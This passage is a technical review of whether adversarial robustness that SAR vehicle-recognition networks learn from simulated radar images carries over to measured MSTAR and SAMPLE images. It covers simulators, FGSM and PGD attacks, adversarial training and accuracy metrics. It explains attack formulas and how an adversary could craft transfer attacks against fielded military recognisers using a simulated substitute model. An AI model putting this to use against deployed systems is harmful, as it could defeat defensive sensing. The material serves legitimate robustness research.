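# Whether adversarial robustness learned on simulated imagery holds on measured sensor data

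## What does it mean to learn robustness from simulated images?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of a computer to name the object in a sensor image. In military ATR, the image comes from a radar, a camera or a thermal imager, often on an aircraft, and the object is a vehicle such as a T-72 tank or a ZIL-131 truck. A model called the recogniser takes a small image cut out around one vehicle, scores every class on a fixed list, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Most recognisers are now deep neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of numbers inside it, on thousands of labelled images until its answers agree with the labels.

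Armed forces rarely have thousands of labelled images of the vehicles they most want to recognise. Engineers make up the shortage by training recognisers on simulated images, which a program computes from a model of the vehicle and the sensor, and then use the recognisers on measured images, which a real sensor records. The two kinds of image differ, and recognisers lose accuracy when they go from simulated to measured images. Both the difference and the loss are called the simulation gap. Separately, researchers train networks to resist adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an image that make a network answer wrongly. The question is whether a recogniser that learns this resistance from simulated images keeps it on measured ones, and whether it loses more of this resistance than of its ordinary accuracy.

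### Why measured images are scarce

Most of the evidence concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A SAR antenna on a moving platform sends out pulses and records the echoes along its path, and a processor combines them into an image as sharp as a much longer antenna would give. "Synthetic" refers to the antenna, so a measured SAR image is not simulated. SAR works at night and through cloud, and metal vehicles echo strongly. The images look little like photographs. A tank appears as a patch of bright points with a shadow behind it, and the points shift, brighten and vanish as the viewing direction changes.

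That sensitivity to direction is the source of much of the demand for data. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained recognisers on measured images from some depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) and tested them at others, always with the same number of training images. Networks trained at a single angle had a clean accuracy (the share of unattacked test images classified correctly) of 83% to 89% on held-back images from that angle. At other angles, average clean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

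In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) list other things that vary besides angle: the radar's settings, the ground under the vehicle, turrets and doors that move, and fuel tanks that crews take off. They argue that nobody can measure all the combinations. Most of them work for Scalian, the French company that builds the simulator in question, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the number of combinations makes it hard to dispute. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) point out in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that measurement is sometimes impossible because the vehicle belongs to someone else or the radar isn't available.

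*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, which describes a set of matched simulated and measured images, says the field still relies on data more than twenty years old, probably because flying a radar on an aircraft is expensive. US defence agencies collected that dataset, MSTAR, in the 1990s by imaging ten military vehicles with radar. In the usual test, networks train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and are tested on 3,203 others taken at 15°. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of SAR recognition studies still rely on MSTAR, which they attribute to secrecy and the difficulty of labelling radar images as well as cost. Their replacement dataset took nearly two years to build and covers 40 vehicle types, all civilian, so it is of little use to anyone who needs images of tanks. Its advertised total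 of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems; Shaya found 97,375 distinct images in the public release.

### From a vehicle model to a radar image

A radar simulation starts with a 3D computer model of the vehicle, a mesh of small flat facets. Camus and colleagues take one model per class from the internet. Such models have many errors, and even small errors in shape change the echo because the wavelength of these radars is about 3 cm. In the 2022 work, the model of the D7 bulldozer had its blade in the air, but photographs from the measurement campaign show it on the ground. The model of the ZIL-131 truck was 40 cm too long and lacked the front winch.

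Next, the engineer gives every facet a material, which determines how strongly it reflects radar waves. This step also involves guesses. For example, Camus and colleagues found that their simulation treated a wooden log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle as metal. The ground also needs a shape and a material, because waves bounce between it and the vehicle.

To compute the echoes, simulators approximate the waves as rays, because solving the full equations of electromagnetism for a tank takes too long when the task calls for tens of thousands of images. The Salsa simulator, which Camus and colleagues use, sends a dense grid of rays at the scene and follows each as it bounces from facet to facet like light off mirrors. At the last facet it computes the field that travels back to the antenna, taking the material into account, and then adds up the contributions of all the rays. Bright points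 appear where surfaces meet at right angles and send the wave straight back. MOCEM, an older simulator from the same company, instead searches the mesh for shapes that dominate a radar echo, such as plates and two- or three-sided corners, and applies a ready-made formula to each. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, trained recognisers on the output of both simulators and reached almost 88% clean accuracy on measured MSTAR images.

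How much detail this step needs has to be tested, and the bounces off the ground matter a lot. Clean accuracy on MSTAR was 77.93% when the 2026 team left them out, 79.43% with a perfectly flat ground, and 86.42% with the best of nine rough surfaces.

The last step is to form the image. *Physics-Based GPU-Accelerated SAR Simulator for ATR Database Generation*, a paper for NATO's research organisation, describes a simulator that imitates a real radar. It computes raw radar data and then focuses them into an image with an algorithm that a real system might use. Salsa and MOCEM can use a simpler method. They place the echoes for a single antenna position directly on a grid, which gives a noiseless "source image" of perfectly sharp points. They then apply the sensor's transfer function, which blurs the points to the radar's resolution and adds its noise. This method is fast, but it loses effects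 that build up as the antenna moves, such as the gradual shift of shadows. Salsa produced 21,600 labelled images, covering ten vehicles at three depression angles and 720 compass directions, in about seven minutes on one graphics card.

Camus and colleagues also use the source image for domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings widely in the hope that the training images cover whatever the real sensor will record. Before each round of training, they randomly change the resolution, noise, vehicle position and clutter (echoes from the ground and surrounding objects) in every image.

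Simulated optical images come from rendering software, which traces visible light from the sun and sky to the textured surface of a 3D model and then into a virtual camera. The SAMPLE radar simulations use corrected versions of vehicle models from the MSTAR program, and the SAMPLE paper suggests rendering optical images of the same models in Blender, an open-source program. A simulated thermal infrared image first needs a temperature for every surface, because the vehicle gives off its own radiation. That temperature depends on the engine, the sun and how recently the crew drove. The software then converts temperature and surface type into radiation, weakens it to account for the air between the vehicle and the detector, and applies the detector's blur and noise.

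### Adversarial examples and their budgets

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with small changes chosen to be as harmful as possible, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Random noise of the same size does far less harm.

A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each of the n pixels by at most ε can shift the total most by raising every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. The total then shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel. When all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is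 then only εm√n, so for an image of 128 by 128 pixels the attacker's perturbation shifts the total 128 times as much as a typical random one. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur.

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is commonly measured in the L∞ or L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels. For example, in a 128 by 128 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 2 lets the attacker either change every pixel by 1/64 or turn four pixels from black to white and leave the rest alone. An L∞ budget of 1/64 allows only the first of these.

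Pixel scale matters more for radar than for photographs. Echo strengths span a huge range, so researchers compress them before giving the image to the network. Shaya, for instance, uses the logarithm. A fixed step on a logarithmic scale is a fixed ratio of echo strength, so it is a much larger physical change in a bright corner of the hull than in a shadow. Two studies that both report "ε = 8/255" may therefore allow the attacker different physical changes if they scale pixels differently.

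Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the recogniser still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, the loss L being a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

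$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct class, δ a perturbation, and S the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation in S that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is the defence, which adjusts the weights so that even this perturbation has little effect. Adversarial training alternates between the two for each batch.

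Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on approximations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each pixel how fast the loss rises as the pixel brightens, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

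If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the best possible attack under an L∞ budget. Under an L2 budget, the best single step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

The loss is a curved surface, though, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

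$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for a projection, which moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the budget. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images of handwritten digits and small photographs, and the attacks ended at nearly the same loss every time. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. The evidence for this conjecture is good, but it comes from digits and photographs. In 2022, Camus and colleagues preferred FGSM to PGD for their radar recognisers, partly because FGSM is faster. It needs one extra pass through the network for each batch, whereas the PGD version that an earlier group had used took 50 steps. They also found that FGSM gave better clean accuracy on measured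 images.

The objective is defined over 𝒟, the distribution from which the training images come. Mądry and colleagues describe a small adversarial loss as a guarantee that no allowed attack will succeed, but the guarantee covers only images from 𝒟. If 𝒟 is the output of a simulator, the objective does not include perturbations of measured images, whose clutter, noise and bright points may make them unlike any image used in training.

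### White-box and transfer attacks

FGSM and PGD need the gradient of the network under attack. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient directly, which is called a white-box attack. Without the weights, the attacker can train a substitute network, attack that, and try the same perturbation on the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works because networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, though it is usually weaker than a white-box attack. The best networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy on the digits and 46% on the photographs under white-box attack, and more than 95% and 64% under transfer attacks.

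A white-box attack has missed the worst perturbations if a transfer attack with the same budget causes more errors. This happened when Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit recogniser against FGSM. Training cut its error rate under white-box FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but FGSM perturbations computed on the older, undefended network gave it an error rate of 19.6%. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper estimate of accuracy under the strongest attack, and with one-step attacks the estimate can be far too high.

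In a military setting, an adversary will rarely have the weights of a fielded recogniser, but it owns the vehicles the recogniser is meant to identify, and it can download a 3D model and run a simulator as easily as anyone else. It could therefore plausibly use a substitute model trained on simulated images to design its attacks too.

### What "robust" and "adversarial" refer to

Papers on target recognition use "robust" for two properties, and a network can have one without the other. The first is resistance to attack, measured by robust accuracy. The second is accuracy on unattacked measured images after training on simulated ones. Camus and colleagues used "Robust" in the second sense in their 2022 title, and reported 75% clean accuracy on measured MSTAR images. They used adversarial training, with an L2 budget of 2, to make the network less dependent on quirks of the simulator, but they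 never attacked a measured image.

A recogniser that copes with a new sensor need not resist an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on images with random noise, moving each pixel up or down by ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Domain randomisation also supplies random variation during training. It may well help a recogniser cope with a new sensor, but that gives no reason to expect it to stop an attacker.

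"Adversarial" also describes training methods that make simulated and measured data hard to tell apart. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network alters simulated images while another tries to distinguish them from measured ones. Domain-adversarial learning applies the same competition to the recogniser's internal features, until the features of simulated and measured images look alike. The adversary in these methods has no perturbation budget and does not attack a finished recogniser, so a network trained this way may be as easy to fool as any other. These methods also need measured images to imitate, which are scarce.

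### Four numbers

Answering the question takes four measurements of one recogniser: its clean and robust accuracy on simulated images, and the same pair on measured images. The drop in clean accuracy from simulated to measured images is how much the simulation gap reduces ordinary accuracy, and the drop in robust accuracy is how much it reduces resistance to attack. Comparing the two drops, in percentage points or in proportion, shows whether resistance suffers more. The comparison is valid only if the attack, norm, budget and pixel scale are the same for simulated and measured images.

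Published work on radar seldom has all four. The 2026 study by Camus and colleagues comes closer than most, and half the table is still empty:

| Test images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | not reported | 93.59%, budget not stated |
| Measured (MSTAR) | 87% | not reported |

The team attacked the simulated test images to make them less like the training images, as a stand-in for the simulation gap. The 93.59% is an average over nine kinds of simulated ground. The attack lowered the recognisers' accuracy less than the real gap did, since they scored lower on unaltered measured images than on attacked simulated ones. Without knowing the attack's budget, we can't infer much from this about their resistance to attack. The figure missing at the bottom right is accuracy on attacked measured images. The team already had the 3,203 measured test images, so scarce data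 doesn't explain why it is missing. It can't be above 87%, the accuracy on unaltered measured images, because an attacker can always leave an image alone, but it could be anywhere below.

High accuracy on clean measured images may partly reflect the background rather than the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every MSTAR image, trained and tested on the remaining clutter, and still got 73.3%, where guessing would give 10%. The training and test images show the same vehicles on the same ground, so the ground helps identify the class. A recogniser trained on measured MSTAR images can exploit this and score 99%. One trained on simulated images with randomly drawn clutter cannot, so part of the gap between 87% and 99% may have nothing to do with the quality of the simulation.

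Networks trained on measured images can also lose accuracy on a slightly different vehicle. Camus and colleagues trained networks on measured images of one T-72 and tested them on others with different equipment, and accuracy on the T-72 class fell from 93.44% to 71.59%. Part of any accuracy lost between simulated and measured images comes from this ordinary variation between tanks, which would also affect robust accuracy on the same images.

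## How closely do simulated radar images match measured ones?

Measuring the simulation gap requires simulated and measured images of the same vehicle, seen from the same direction. One public dataset, SAMPLE, provides these by pairing measured images from the MSTAR campaign of the 1990s with simulated ones, so what MSTAR contains limits what researchers can learn from SAMPLE.

### MSTAR and SAMPLE

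The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced MSTAR, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). The X-band radar, with a wavelength of about 3 cm, viewed each vehicle from almost every degree of azimuth, the compass direction of the view. Eight of the ten classes in the usual test contain a single vehicle. The other two, the BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle and the T72, contain three each, which differ in details such as side skirts. The training and test images show the same vehicles on the same ground, and Camus and colleagues point out that the azimuths are nearly identical too, so only the 2° change in depression angle separates the two sets.

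AFRL released SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment) in 2019. The public part has 1,345 pairs of synthetic and measured images, and a larger version is open to US government employees and contractors. Five of its ten vehicle types are also among the usual ten MSTAR classes. These are the 2S1 howitzer, the BMP2, the BTR70 personnel carrier, the T72 and the ZSU23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The other five are American vehicles, namely the M1 and M60 tanks, the M2 infantry fighting vehicle, the M35 truck and the M548 cargo carrier. Each class shows one individual vehicle. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists between 96 pairs (BTR70) and 178 pairs (M548) per class.

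The images are 128 by 128 pixels, with a resolution of 0.3 m. They cover only azimuths from 10° to 80° and elevations from 14° to 17°. (Elevation is the radar's angle above the horizon as seen from the vehicle, which on flat ground at these ranges is practically the depression angle.) The usual split puts the 806 pairs at 14° to 16° in the training set and the 539 pairs at 17° in the test set. A recogniser trained only on simulated images is therefore tested on measured images from a slightly steeper angle, so the test always combines a small change of angle with the change from simulated to measured.

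Raeker, Hill and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving SAR ATR using synthetic data via transfer learning* that some measured images appear in both datasets. They removed the shared images because a study that trains on one dataset and tests on the other can end up testing on its own training images. They also give SAMPLE's azimuths as 280° to 351°. Subtracting those from 360° gives 9° to 80°, so the two descriptions probably refer to the same views with the angle counted in opposite directions.

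### How AFRL matched a pair

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes the time-consuming work of matching 3D models to real vehicles. The researchers started with models that the MSTAR program had made of its own vehicles. They corrected errors, fixed facets that faced the wrong way, and rejected models that lacked detail or major parts. For each class, they chose one vehicle, identified by its serial number, as the ground truth. They then compared the model with photographs and written reports from the measurement campaign, and adjusted its doors, hatches and other moving parts until it matched them. Because the wavelength is so short, they checked small hatches and equipment to within about 3 cm.

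The simulated images also use MSTAR's collection parameters, pixel spacing and method of forming the image. If the matching succeeded, any difference between the two images of a pair comes from the ground, the simplified physics and the idealised shape of the vehicle, rather than from an open hatch or a coarser resolution.

### What still differs

The most obvious difference is the ground, which is flat, evenly rough and empty in the simulation, whereas the real site had different soils, slopes, rocks and plants. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), this uniform surface makes the simulated ground reflect a different amount of energy from the real ground and gives it a different level of speckle, the grain that appears when echoes from many small objects within one pixel reinforce or cancel each other. The SAMPLE team saw the mismatch and assumed that a successful recogniser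 would learn to ignore the background. This seems optimistic, because Shaya found that networks can identify most MSTAR vehicles from the clutter alone.

Choosing a brightness for the simulated ground is hard because nobody knows in advance where the vehicle will stand. Camus and colleagues put the average MSTAR clutter near −15 decibels. An ordinary network trained on simulated images with the ground at that level reached 43% clean accuracy on measured images. When they trained the same network on identical vehicles with the ground at −20 decibels, about a third as strong, it reached 26%.

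The computer models of the vehicles also lack the dents, dirt and small manufacturing variations of real ones. The ray approximation leaves out part of the electromagnetic behaviour that a full solution would capture. As a result, some bright points in a simulated image are too strong, too weak or in the wrong place.

These errors show up in simple statistics. Peng and colleagues find that the simulated and measured halves of SAMPLE differ in mean and standard deviation. *IRASNet* (2024) presents a recogniser designed to depend less on clutter. It reports that, because of this difference, the segmentation algorithm that separates the vehicle from its surroundings needed different settings for simulated and measured images. Peng and colleagues also rank the image pairs by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between matching pixels. This measure weights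 every pixel equally, and the vehicle fills only a small part of the image, so a high error may come more from differences in the ground than in the vehicle.

Simulated and measured images can also be compared through a network's internal features. The SAMPLE team trained a network on measured images, removed its last layer, and recorded the numbers that the remaining layers produced for every image in the dataset. They then plotted the results with t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map. Simulated and measured images of the same vehicle mostly landed in the same region, but side by side rather than mixed. The team called this promising, but it is weak evidence because t-SNE distorts distances and a network trained on measured images may not rely on the features that are wrong in simulated ones. None of these comparisons involved an attack.

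Different simulators can produce opposite patterns of errors. In SAMPLE, according to its makers, the simulated vehicles match the measured ones in position, orientation and amplitude, but the backgrounds clearly differ. In 2025 Camus and colleagues compared a measured image of a BMP2 with images from their two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa. The clutter agreed so closely in strength and statistical distribution that they found the images hard to tell apart by eye without labels. The vehicle itself still differed, and which simulator came closer depended on the part of the vehicle. They had set the radar's noise and blur from known values but had taken the vehicle model from the internet. Simulated images can therefore have quite different faults, and a result on one simulated set may not carry over to another.

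### What pixel scaling does to the comparison

A radar image starts as a grid of complex numbers, one per pixel, whose magnitude gives the strength of the echo. SAMPLE includes both the complex data and PNG images of the magnitude. Most recognisers take images with 8 bits per pixel, or 256 grey levels, and converting to this format can increase or hide the difference between SAMPLE's simulated and measured images.

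Suppose the brightest point on a hull is 10,000 times as strong as the ground. If the conversion keeps values in proportion and sets the brightest point to 255, the ground rounds to 0 and disappears. Camus and colleagues avoid this by first compressing the values with a quarter power magnitude (QPM) table, which takes their fourth root. This reduces the ratio from 10,000 to 10, so the ground ends up near level 25. When they added MSTAR images to SAMPLE, they applied the same table, because a different one would have introduced differences unrelated to the vehicles.

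Raeker and colleagues keep only the 500 strongest pixels of each image, about 3% of a 128 by 128 image, and divide them by the largest. This removes nearly all the ground, where simulated and measured images differ most, but it also removes the shadow and makes the whole image depend on one pixel. If the simulator makes one corner of a vehicle 16 times too strong, every other pixel falls to a sixteenth of its proper value, or to half if a fourth root is taken. A single wrong bright point can therefore make a simulated image darker and flatter than its measured partner, even where the rest of the physics is right.

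In *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment*, Scarnati and Lewis (2019) smoothed away speckle, reduced the number of grey levels and transferred clutter to make simulated and measured images look more alike. Fewer grey levels help because slightly different pixel values round to the same level.

On a logarithmic scale, a fixed step in pixel value multiplies the echo strength by the same ratio for every pixel, but on a fourth-root scale the ratio is larger for dim pixels than for bright ones. Peng and colleagues let their attacks change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels out of 255. On a fourth-root image, raising a bright pixel from level 200 to 216 multiplies the echo strength by about 1.4, while raising a ground pixel from 25 to 41 multiplies it by about 7. If the simulator made the ground darker, at level 15, the same step would multiply the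 echo strength by about 18. The same ε would then allow a larger physical change to the simulated image than to its measured partner, even if both used the same pixel scale.

### Is SAMPLE too favourable?

Researchers disagree about how hard the SAMPLE dataset is as a test. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) uses it to test how well a network performs on unfamiliar data, on the ground that the dataset's simulated and measured images differ substantially. Camus and colleagues think the dataset is much too easy.

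Their main complaint is that the vehicle models behind the simulated images drew on notes and photographs of the actual vehicles. An army that needs to recognise an enemy's tank will rarely have such notes. SAMPLE also has no variants within a class, so the simulated T72 is always the same variant as the T72 in the test. Its narrow range of azimuths leaves out the front, side and rear views, which Camus and colleagues suspect are the hardest.

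The complaint about alignment is that it depends on already knowing which vehicle is in the image. According to Camus and colleagues, the SAMPLE team shifted each measured image until the vehicle was in exactly the same position as in its simulated partner. (The shift was circular, so pixels pushed off one edge came back on the other.) Aligning a new image this way would require a simulated image of the same vehicle at the same angle, but the recogniser is meant to identify the vehicle in the first place. Centring the vehicle without a simulated partner is also difficult, because radar captures only part of it.

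To find out how much this matters, Camus and colleagues restored the original, unshifted measured images to the test set and added MSTAR images of the other T72 and BMP2 vehicles. They then retrained with ten methods that an earlier group had tried on SAMPLE. The best clean accuracy fell from 91% to 49%, or to 66% when they shifted the training images at random so that position mattered less. The drop shows that high clean accuracy on SAMPLE depends partly on conditions that a fielded recogniser won't have, but the experiment can't separate the effects of alignment and variants because it changed both together.

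Camus and colleagues have a commercial reason to find fault with a rival dataset, but the SAMPLE team itself describes the close matching and gives a sensible reason for it. Holding the vehicle's pose and the radar's settings fixed lets researchers study the difference that simulation alone introduces. However, the close matching also makes the dataset less useful for predicting performance on unfamiliar vehicles.

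In 2022, Camus and colleagues built an alternative that bases the simulation's level of detail on what an engineer would know. The simulation should copy the radar accurately, because an air force knows its own radar, but it should only approximate the vehicle and should not try to reproduce the ground. They gave generic materials to the parts of vehicle models from the internet, then used MOCEM to simulate each vehicle every half degree around a full circle. The run took two weeks on two ordinary computers.

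| | SAMPLE | MOCEM set (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated images | 1,345 | 21,600 |
| Measured partner for each image | Yes | No; tested on MSTAR |
| Vehicle models | MSTAR program's own, corrected from photographs and reports | Taken from the internet, one per class |
| Azimuth | 10° to 80° | Full circle |
| Elevation or depression | 14° to 17° | 16° to 18°; measured test images at 15° |
| Position of the vehicle | Measured images shifted to match | Not matched |

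They checked their models against the few photographs they had and the D7's manual, and listed the errors. Besides the errors in the D7's blade, the ZIL131's length and the ZSU23-4's log, the D7 model was 25 cm too wide and 30 cm too long. The ZIL131 had no rear bumper or axle tree. The BTR60's rear spoilers were too high and formed corners that produced bright echoes absent from the measured images. The T62 had the wrong turret shape and a misplaced fuel barrel, and the T72's turret and gun pointed in the wrong direction. A 30 cm error is about one resolution cell of the radar but ten wavelengths, which is enough to change which echoes reinforce each other.

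These faults don't necessarily make the MOCEM images worse training material. Camus and colleagues trained the same plain network on 386 images from each set, covering the five shared vehicles, and tested it on the altered measured images. Clean accuracy was 36% with SAMPLE's simulated images and 43% with MOCEM's. When they added random shifts, accuracy was 50% with SAMPLE's and 37% with MOCEM's. They conclude that the two sets may represent real radar images about equally well. With so few training images and such low scores, the result mainly suggests that careful vehicle modelling helps less than expected once the test vehicles vary and are off-centre.

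### What pairs make possible

MOCEM's simulated images are not paired with measured ones, so a researcher can only compare a recogniser's average accuracy on the two sets. If the measured set contains more difficult angles, accuracy on it will be lower, and the researcher may wrongly attribute the drop to the simulator. SAMPLE has matched pairs, so a researcher can test whether a recogniser's output changes between simulated and measured images of the same vehicle in the same pose, seen from the same angle.

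Pairs also make small differences easier to detect. Suppose a recogniser's robust accuracy is about 70% on both simulated and measured images. With 539 unrelated images of each kind, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. With 539 pairs, only the pairs where the recogniser succeeds on one image and fails on the other add uncertainty. If those are a tenth of the pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger in both cases, because images taken a degree or two apart are nearly identical.

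One can also compare how a network would respond to an attack, by comparing the loss gradients that an attacker would follow. Write *g*ₛ for the gradient on the simulated image and *g*ₘ for the gradient on the measured one. The similarity of the two directions is

$$\cos(g_s, g_m) = \frac{g_s \cdot g_m}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g_m\rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means that the same changes do the most harm to both images, and a value near 0 means that the attack directions are unrelated. Peng and colleagues compared these directions for all 1,345 pairs of simulated and measured images. For each pair, they computed the attack direction of a network trained on simulated images, using the simulated image, and compared it with the directions of eleven networks trained on measured images, using the measured image. The average similarity was slightly positive for most pairs. Unrelated directions would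 typically give values within about 0.02 of zero, even in an image of only 64 by 64 pixels, so a slight similarity can still be more than chance.

That comparison changes both the network and the image. Isolating the effect of the image would require comparing a single network's gradients on the simulated and measured images in each pair. Both comparisons depend on the alignment that Camus and colleagues object to, because they multiply the gradients pixel by pixel and so make sense only if the vehicle sits in the same place in both images. An attacker who doesn't know exactly where the vehicle will appear would have a harder time transferring a perturbation from a simulated image to a measured one.

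### Successors to SAMPLE

*SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, a 2023 paper by three AFRL-linked researchers, Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, extended the dataset with the rest of the public MSTAR images, including variants of the target vehicles and outliers (objects that a recogniser should decline to name). This answers part of the criticism, since a test can now include a T72 that the simulation didn't copy. However, the added images are measured and have no simulated counterparts. The paper also defines experiments that test more than accuracy, such as how well a recogniser handles unknown objects, but that is a different ability from resisting an attack.

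In *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) studied how closely a vehicle model must match the vehicle, a question the SAMPLE team had left open. They moved the corner points of a 3D model by random amounts, simulated radar images from the distorted model, and measured the effect on a recogniser. They chose SLICY, an MSTAR test object made of simple radar reflectors, because its echoes are easy to interpret, but a tank has many more parts that can be wrong. The paper also lists a SAMPLE+ alongside SAMPLE among the datasets used in earlier work.

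Newer simulated sets are larger and more varied, but they have not added matched pairs of simulated and measured images. The 2026 set from Camus and colleagues has 648,000 images of the ten MSTAR vehicles, with 30 different ground surfaces for each view. They again did not try to fit the models to the measured vehicles. The set gives a recogniser far more variation to learn from than SAMPLE does, but none of its images has a measured counterpart.

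## When would robustness fall more than clean accuracy?

Robust accuracy can fall by fewer percentage points than clean accuracy and still lose a larger share of its starting value, if it starts lower. Suppose a recogniser adversarially trained on simulated images has 95% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy on simulated test images, and 80% and 48% on their measured counterparts. In this hypothetical case, clean accuracy falls by 15 percentage points and robust accuracy by 12, but clean accuracy loses 15.8% of its starting value and robust accuracy loses 20%.

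### Counting the loss

Another option is to measure robustness only on the images that the recogniser gets right without an attack. These include every image it gets right under attack, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. We can call the share of these images that it still gets right under attack conditional robustness. In the example, it fell by 3.2 points, from 63.2% on simulated images (60 of every 95) to 60% on measured ones (48 of every 80).

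Robust accuracy R is clean accuracy C multiplied by conditional robustness Q. With subscripts s for simulated and m for measured,

$$\frac{R_m}{R_s} = \frac{C_m}{C_s}\times\frac{Q_m}{Q_s}, \qquad 0.80 = 0.842 \times 0.95$$

Robust accuracy falls by a larger proportion than clean accuracy exactly when conditional robustness falls. In the example, most of the 20% loss comes from vehicles that the recogniser no longer identifies even without an attack. Weaker resistance to attack on the vehicles it still identifies accounts for about 5%.

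*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) splits the errors under attack differently, into images that the classifier gets wrong anyway and images that it gets right but an attacker can make it misclassify. It calls the second group's share of all images the adversarial rate. In the example, this rate falls from 35% to 32% because the recogniser gets fewer images right to begin with, so the drop does not show that robustness improved.

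*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) also reports how often an attack fails to change the network's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. This helps show whether low robust accuracy comes from instability or from ordinary mistakes. A recogniser might label every measured BMP2 a T72, with or without an attack. Its robust accuracy on the BMP2 would be zero, but a defence against attacks wouldn't help.

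The 48% itself shows how often a fielded recogniser will be right under attack. Conditional robustness and the share of accuracy lost are more informative than points lost about whether resistance learned in simulation holds on measured images, because a recogniser that starts with 10% robust accuracy can't lose more than 10 points. Shares can mislead when performance is very poor, though. With ten classes, a recogniser that has learned nothing useful still gets about 10% of clean images right by chance, while an attacker can push its robust accuracy close to zero, so clean accuracy tends to keep a larger share.

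Whether robustness falls more than clean accuracy can depend on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists an adversarially trained network whose clean accuracy fell from 83.34% to 64.96%, on average, when the test photographs changed. Its robust accuracy fell from 43.33% to 25.35%. Both fell by about 18 points, which was 22% of the original clean accuracy and 41% of the original robust accuracy.

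Small test sets can make the comparison imprecise. On SAMPLE's 539 measured test images, a robust accuracy of 48% has a standard error of 2.2 points. Conditional robustness has a larger standard error because it uses only the images that the recogniser classifies correctly, about 431 in the example. If we ignore the pairing, its fall from 63.2% to 60% has a standard error of 3.2 points, as large as the fall itself.

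### Effective robustness

None of these measures shows how much another recogniser would have lost. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example with two classifiers. One goes from 80% on the standard test images to 75% on a changed set, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the changed images but loses 14 points rather than 5. To separate a classifier's general quality from its ability to cope with the change, they define effective robustness as

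$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

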